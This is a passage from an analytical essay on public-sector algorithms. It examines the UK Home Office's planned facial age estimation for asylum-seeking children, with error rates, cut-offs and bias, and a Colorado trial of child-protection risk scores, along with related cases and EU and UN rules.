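People also need reasons they can contest. A claimant who is told only "You have a high risk score" has nothing specific to dispute. Many victims of Robodebt would have seen the error at once if they had been told "We divided your yearly income of A$26,000 equally among 26 fortnights". If a language model drafted the decision, its explanation may not describe how it reached the answer, so the reasons should be facts and rules that someone can check independently. Contesting a decision is a burden for people who may be ill or frightened, and contestable reasons work much better with free advice and a pause in debt collection during the appeal. After a successful challenge, the agency should also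 have to look for everyone else affected by the same error.

An official has to be responsible for acting on all this, and should be senior enough to switch the system off and close enough to it to read the error rates every month. A prime minister formally responsible for a procurement system is too remote, and a clerk who approves its rankings has too little power. The official's name should appear on the published figures and on the letters people receive. The agency might use this person as a scapegoat, so the record should also show who chose the target and the threshold, and who refused any request to suspend the system.

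Naming these people might even reduce the outrage deficit, since participants in Bigman and colleagues' study reacted strongly to what they knew about an algorithm's designers. But those designers were openly sexist or openly egalitarian, and an ordinary official's name may have much less effect.

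## Children: when an even-handed system removes a deliberate protection

Supervisors usually check whether a system favours anyone without good reason. That isn't enough for children, because the law favours them on purpose. Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes a child's best interests a primary consideration in every official action that concerns children.

When officials are unsure whether someone needs protection, the law often gives that person the benefit of the doubt. For example, British officials treat an asylum seeker of doubtful age as a child until someone has properly assessed their age. This rule treats the two possible mistakes differently, accepting that some adults will pass as children so that fewer children end up among adults.

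Software does not give a possible child the benefit of the doubt unless someone designs it to. Developers usually train an age-estimation model to keep its errors small on average, and a guess two years too high counts as much as one two years too low. An agency that only checks whether the estimate is above 18 has removed the protection, even if the model is fairly accurate and nobody involved is prejudiced. The agency can restore it by choosing a higher threshold, but it will then mistake more adults for children.

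### How Britain decides who is a child

Many young people who cross the Channel in small boats have no documents. If an immigration officer doubts that one of them is under 18, two officers must separately judge the person's appearance and demeanour. Without other good evidence of age, they may treat the person as an adult only if both think these "very strongly" suggest someone significantly over 18. Otherwise the person goes to a local authority, whose social workers may carry out a fuller assessment.

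*Assessing age*, the June 2026 staff guidance from the Home Office (the interior ministry), calls this a deliberate "large margin of error" in favour of the claim to be a child. It gives no specific age for "significantly over 18", but it tells officers not to rely on appearance and demeanour alone in borderline cases, such as people between 16 and 20.

In the fuller assessment, assessors decide only which age is more likely than not. The Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to these assessments, has noted that the claimed child should get any benefit of the doubt at this stage too, and that appearance and demeanour are notoriously unreliable signs of age. Still, most of the protection comes from the high threshold at the first stage.

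A mistake at that stage is hard to undo. Jha (2026), in *Classified Before Heard*, explains that there is no appeal against the first decision, only judicial review, a court case about whether officials acted lawfully. A young person whom officers judge to be an adult goes into adult accommodation, may be detained, and loses safeguards such as having a responsible adult at the asylum interview. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, interviewed a boy from central Africa who said border officials had told him he was too tall to be 16. They decided he was 26, and he went to live with hundreds of adults.

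Officers make many such mistakes. Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation* reports that officers judged 1,885 people to be adults in the second half of 2025. Later assessments found that 326 of them, or 17%, were children, and another 377 cases were still open. If everyone in the open cases was a child, the share would be 37%. Both percentages assume that everyone who didn't get a fuller assessment was an adult.

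An official inspection also raised doubts about earlier decisions. According to EIN's *Home Office to trial AI estimation tool for assessing age*, local authorities took up 38 sampled cases in which the Home Office had judged someone to be an adult, and found that 22 of the people were children. Jha instead reports 22 of the 29 cases that local authorities had decided. The inspector warned that the sample was small. He also suggested that the Home Office's critics should accept that some migrants lie about their age, and that the Home Office should accept that it gets some decisions wrong.

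All these figures concern children whom officers mistook for adults. They don't show how many adults passed as children and then shared a home or a classroom with children.

### The Home Office's plan

In July 2025 the border minister, Angela Eagle, told Parliament that facial age estimation, which works from a photograph, was likely to be the most cost-effective way to improve these decisions. It is much faster and cheaper than X-rays or MRI scans, which the government had also considered. The Home Office is testing the software in 2026 and intends to use it at the border from 2027.

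The Home Office guide *Facial age estimation* (May 2026) presents the software as a way for officers to test their judgement against an estimate with known limits. It says the method is repeatable and doesn't rely on personal history. These are claims about consistency and, less directly, impartiality, since a sullen manner or an implausible story can't influence the estimate. But a photograph still contains information about the person, including signs of sex and ancestry.

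The guide also lists safeguards. An officer will always make the decision, and will not use the software if satisfied from the start that someone is a child. The benefit-of-the-doubt policy will continue. The Home Office adds that the software can have its own margin of error, as it does in shops. A retailer that must not sell alcohol to anyone under 18 often sets a "challenge age" of 25 and asks anyone who seems younger for proof of age. But the guide does not give a challenge age for asylum seekers.

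The government has also stressed catching adults. In a November 2025 press release quoted by Lighthouse Reports, it promised that AI would "root out illegal migrants gaming the system by posing as children". A ministry has reason to choose a lower threshold if it mainly wants to catch adults than if it mainly wants to protect children. Impartiality seems to have been a minor part of the case for adoption, well behind cost, speed and enforcement.

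### Where to set the cut-off

An invented example shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose a system overestimates age by 0.5 years on average, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years. The typical error is then about 2.4 years, close to the 2.5 years that the Home Office gives for the best systems at ages 16 to 18.

The average estimate for a 17-year-old is 17.5. On a bell curve, 43% of estimates for 17-year-olds would fall above a cut-off of 18, which is a sixth of a standard deviation higher than that average, and 0.6% would fall above a cut-off of 25, which is 2.5 standard deviations higher. The other column comes from the same calculation for 23-year-olds, whose average estimate is 23.5.

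| Cut-off | 17-year-olds classed as adults | 23-year-olds classed as children |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 43% | 3% |
| 20.5 | 16% | 16% |
| 23 | 3% | 43% |
| 25 | 0.6% | 69% |

A cut-off of 20.5 is even-handed between these two ages, so giving the benefit of the doubt requires a higher one. With 500 people of each age, moving the cut-off from 20.5 to 25 would spare 76 children from being classed as adults and class 266 more adults as children, or about three and a half adults for every child spared.

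Whether this is a good exchange depends on what happens after each kind of mistake. A child placed in adult accommodation may have nobody looking out for them, while a fuller assessment can still correct the mistake of treating an adult as a child. Until then, though, a local authority has to house that adult, possibly alongside vulnerable children. The comparison with shops is also imperfect. A 23-year-old who fails a check at the till can show a driving licence, but most people in these disputes have no documents, so a high cut-off works only if there are enough social workers to assess everyone below it.

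### What the tests found

The Home Office tested seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly visa and residence-permit photographs, and refused to release the results. Lighthouse Reports obtained a leaked copy of the report, dated April 2025. The best-performing system tended to overestimate teenagers' ages, and on average put 17-year-olds above 18. Its average error for men and boys from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups. For girls from the region it was 4.6 years, large enough for the system to classify a 14-year-old as an adult. Sub-Saharan Africans were also the largest group among people whose ages officials questioned in 2025.

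It isn't clear whether that system came from Cognitec, the German company that won the contract. Lighthouse Reports analysed results for Cognitec's software published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests such systems on millions of official photographs. With a cut-off of 18, the software classed more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults when given good photographs from immigration offices, and more than two thirds when given hurried webcam pictures from the US border. Photographs from Dover may look more like the webcam pictures, because the Home Office's report described pictures taken at first encounter as "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people.

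Errors also varied by origin. In every set of photographs, the software estimated that more than half of 16-year-olds from West Africa were over 18, but fewer than a quarter of those from Eastern Europe. The difference between the sexes was less consistent, with boys faring worse in the border photographs and girls in the better ones. Cognitec replied that all the algorithms NIST tests have such biases, often because of image quality, and that its own biases are low compared with those of similarly accurate systems.

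Raising the cut-off reduces these errors but seems to make the bias worse. With a cut-off of 18, a 16-year-old from West Africa was more than twice as likely as one from Eastern Europe to be classed as an adult, and with a cut-off of 24, more than ten times as likely.

Moon and Guha's point about the highest risk scores applies here too. Suppose that, in the invented example, the software overestimates ages in a second group by 2.5 years on average, compared with 0.5 years in the first. With a cut-off of 18, the system classes 69% of the second group's 17-year-olds as adults and 43% of the first group's, a ratio of 1.6. With a cut-off of 25, the figures are 3.3% and 0.6%, a ratio of more than five. But the higher cut-off reduces the gap from 26 percentage points to less than three, and protects nearly all the children in both groups from being classed as adults. The larger ratio is therefore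 a poor reason to choose a lower cut-off, though it is a reason to improve the software.

None of these tests shows whether the software is better or worse than the officers. Its error rate of two thirds can't be directly compared with their 17%, because the first is the share of 16-year-olds whom the software takes for adults, and the second is the share of people judged adults by officers who turn out to be children. For a fair comparison, the Home Office could run the software on photographs of people whose age is no longer in dispute, and publish the software's and the officers' errors by age, sex and origin. Even then, many of the ages treated as correct would be social workers' conclusions, which could be wrong.

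### Would the estimate help an officer?

A second opinion is most useful when it tends to be wrong about different people than the first. The software and the officer judge the same face, so if a boy has an early beard and skin weathered by months of travel, both may estimate his age as 22. Their agreement would make the officer more confident without making the decision more likely to be right. The Home Office already warns staff in its guidance that a hard journey can make someone look older. It also forbids the second officer to judge age from a photograph, partly because lighting and camera quality affect how old a person looks.

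Human Rights Watch's Anna Bacciarelli, quoted in Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*, fears automation bias. The evidence for this bias is weaker than campaigners suggest, since people in the Dutch experiments followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert. Selective adherence may be a greater danger. Officers will consult the software only when they already doubt someone's claim to be a child, so an estimate of 20 could seem to confirm their doubts. Yet a system with these error rates will often estimate that a 17-year-old is 20.

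One way to avoid this would be to let a low estimate support a person's claim to be a child, but never let a high estimate count against it. If two officers have judged someone to be an adult and the software's estimate is below 25, the person would go to a local authority for a fuller assessment. Under such a rule the software could only add to the protection children have now, though some adults would also benefit. The guide proposes nothing like this, and the Home Office did not answer questions about how officers would use the tool, according to *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers' Faces for Age Checks*, a 2026 WIRED article.

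### Opposition and the current position

Jha's main objection is that the tool is used in the first decision, which determines which protections apply and is usually made before the young person has spoken to a lawyer. This objection would apply even if the software were accurate. Jha adds that the tool escapes most of the rules meant for high-risk AI because the Home Office calls it "assistive". POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, also describes regulation as fragmented, with data protection, human rights and equality law each covering a part.

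Days before the announcement, the government also disbanded its scientific advisory committee on age estimation, whose members were among the people best placed to check the plan. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the committee, suspects it did so because the members "would have been quite damning about" the technology. By Cole's account in EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*, the reason given was that their expertise was too specialised to be relevant. That reason is weak, because the software depends on how faces grow and age, and the members studied growth and ageing in the body.

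*EFF Joins 60+ Groups Urging the UK to Halt Face Estimation* (Collings, 2026) reports that in June 2026 more than 60 organisations asked the border minister to halt the plan. Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* argues that trials often lead to wider use and that advisory tools tend to become authoritative. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium accepted that the software might help, but only as part of a wider assessment. It asked for independent validation and a published assessment of the effects on children's rights.

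The Home Office has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to review its tests and trials. But in October 2026 the Home Secretary was still refusing to publish the official impact assessments, according to *Email Shabana Mahmood*, by the campaign group Foxglove. Without those assessments or a stated cut-off, nobody outside the government can tell whether children will keep the benefit of the doubt in practice.

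### A score that seems to have protected children

The best evidence in favour of algorithms in child protection comes from a randomised trial that Grimon and Mills (*Better Together*, 2026) ran in one of Colorado's largest counties. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports of suspected abuse or neglect.

Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers reviewed the new reports and decided which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families, they could also look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. A formula used past records to estimate how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years, and the score was based on that estimate. The teams didn't have to use the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

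Grimon and Mills then checked hospital records from the whole state. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, such as those for injuries or drug exposure, into an index of harm. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

| | Change when teams could see the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Index of harm | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
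| Hospital admissions for injuries | 21% lower | 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 60% lower | 0.004 |

The fall in injuries is large but narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (0.05), and the researchers did not plan the analysis of the worst 1% in advance. The score also did not clearly change how many children entered foster care or were the subject of a new report. Overall, a benefit is likely, but its size is uncertain.

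The teams achieved this without investigating more families or concentrating on children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. When teams could see the score, the children they decided not to investigate suffered less harm later than uninvestigated children in the comparison group, and investigators found injuries more often in the families they visited. The teams' notes also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that, with the score, the teams didn't have to piece together a family's history and had more time to think about what had just happened.

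The results on fairness are encouraging but weak. The gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others shrank by 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Among children with low risk scores, teams without the score investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children, while teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

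Grimon and Mills also simulated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the families with the highest scores. Harm would probably have been no lower than when teams had the score, and the county would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children.

### What was different about the design

Several features of the Colorado tool may explain its success, though the trial didn't vary them and so can't show which of them mattered.

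Probably most important, the workers, like the hotline staff mentioned earlier, knew things the formula didn't. The formula used past records but not the new allegation, which the team heard in full before anyone looked up the score. The workers' training included examples of when the score should not decide the matter. A child with no history would get a low score, but state law required an investigation if the report clearly alleged sexual abuse. The tool therefore couldn't remove that protection, whatever its error rates.

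The workers also knew what the score predicted and what went into it, and they decided in teams whose members had to agree. Fairness improved somewhat more with larger teams, but the county didn't assign team sizes at random. The investigators who visited families had no access to the score, so a high number couldn't influence how they saw the home.

Facial age estimation lacks the first of these features. It gives an officer another estimate based on the face in front of them, whereas the Colorado score summarised records that a busy team might have missed. The trial therefore supports careful use of algorithms to protect children, but it gives little reason to expect facial age estimation to work.

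### Allegheny County and Japan

The Colorado tool derives from one that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in 2016. The older tool also gives a score from 1 to 20, but the county tells staff to investigate by default when the score is very high.

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks criticised the Pennsylvania screening algorithm in *Automating Inequality* (2018) as poverty profiling, because it draws on records of public services that poorer families use more. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University estimated in 2022 that the call screeners mentioned earlier cut the racial gap in investigation rates to 9 percentage points, from the 20 that the algorithm alone would have produced. The county objected that the algorithm never makes decisions alone. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department was looking into whether the tool discriminated against disabled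 parents, since it used data about disability and mental health. The Colorado model did not use disability data.

Some evidence also supports the county. Grimon and Mills cite two studies, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince and by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which found that racial disparities in child-protection decisions fell after agencies introduced such scores. Both results could be true, because workers can make less biased decisions with a tool than they did without it, even if the tool is more biased than they are. For a family, the relevant comparison is between the whole process before the tool was introduced and after.

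Japan's Children and Families Agency spent about ¥1 billion on software to judge whether a child who might be suffering abuse needed to go into temporary custody. In March 2025 the Yomiuri Shimbun reported that the agency had shelved the project, before the software was in use, after senior child-welfare staff reviewed its scores for 100 past cases and found about 60 of them doubtful. One child had described a violent attack by the mother, but the software gave a very low score, apparently because there were no bruises.

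The Japanese software learned from about 5,000 past cases, each described by 91 items that often recorded whether something was present but not how serious it was. The Colorado model learned from about 500,000 past records, and people assessed the current allegation. The Japanese software was supposed to assess the allegation itself, but a checklist is a poor substitute for listening to the child. The agency deserves credit for testing the software on real cases first and acting on the result.

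### What European and UN rules require

The EU's AI Act doesn't bind the UK, and it contains no general rule that doubt must favour a child. It bans systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities to manipulate people in seriously harmful ways. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to consider whether those systems are likely to harm people under 18. The high-risk list includes tools that help authorities examine asylum applications, so an EU country that copied the British plan would probably have to meet these duties once they take effect. It is less certain that the list covers child-protection scores, because it doesn't explicitly mention investigations of families.

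Under European asylum rules that took effect in June 2026, authorities may not assess an applicant's age solely from physical appearance or demeanour, and they must assume the applicant is a minor if doubt remains after a proper assessment. An age estimate from a photograph could therefore be at most one piece of evidence.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the convention, takes a similar view. In *N.B.F. v Spain* (2018), which Jha discusses, the Committee called age determination "of fundamental importance" because the result decides whether someone gets a child's protection. In 2017 guidance issued with the UN's committee on migrant workers, it asked states to assess physical and psychological development together, to give the person being assessed the benefit of the doubt, and to allow an appeal. In its 2021 guidance on the digital environment, it added that automated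 decisions based on biased data can amount to discrimination against children.

The guidance is less binding than the convention itself, but it identifies the clearest gap in the British plan, which is that young people have no right of appeal against the first decision. Software that makes the decision look more scientific may make a court challenge harder to win.

### Do children trust machines more than adults?

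Adults often rate a machine as more impartial than a person, but there is little research on whether children do. Most studies test whom young children believe about simple facts, so they measure perceived reliability rather than perceived fairness.

In *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024) showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a robot and a human naming objects. When both had been right before, the children tended to prefer the robot's answers, and they were also more willing to share a secret with it. If the robot had made mistakes, older children's preference shifted towards the human. Li and Yow (2024) found that preschoolers trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate person, but that the younger ones trusted an inaccurate person more than an inaccurate robot. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022) found that as children get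 older, they increasingly turn to voice assistants for facts and to people for personal matters.

Di Dio and colleagues (2020) came closer to studying fairness when they had five- and six-year-olds divide rewards with a human or a robot partner. The children behaved much the same with both. This suggests they applied the same standard of fairness to each, but it isn't evidence that they thought either partner was fairer.

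These children were much younger than the people in British age disputes, and a friendly robot that names toys is very different from a camera at a border. A 16-year-old whom an officer has just refused to believe might well welcome a machine's estimate, like the adults who chose an algorithm when they expected a human to be biased against them. But a girl from Sudan who hoped the camera would be fairer would have no way of knowing that its estimates tend to be least accurate for girls from her region.
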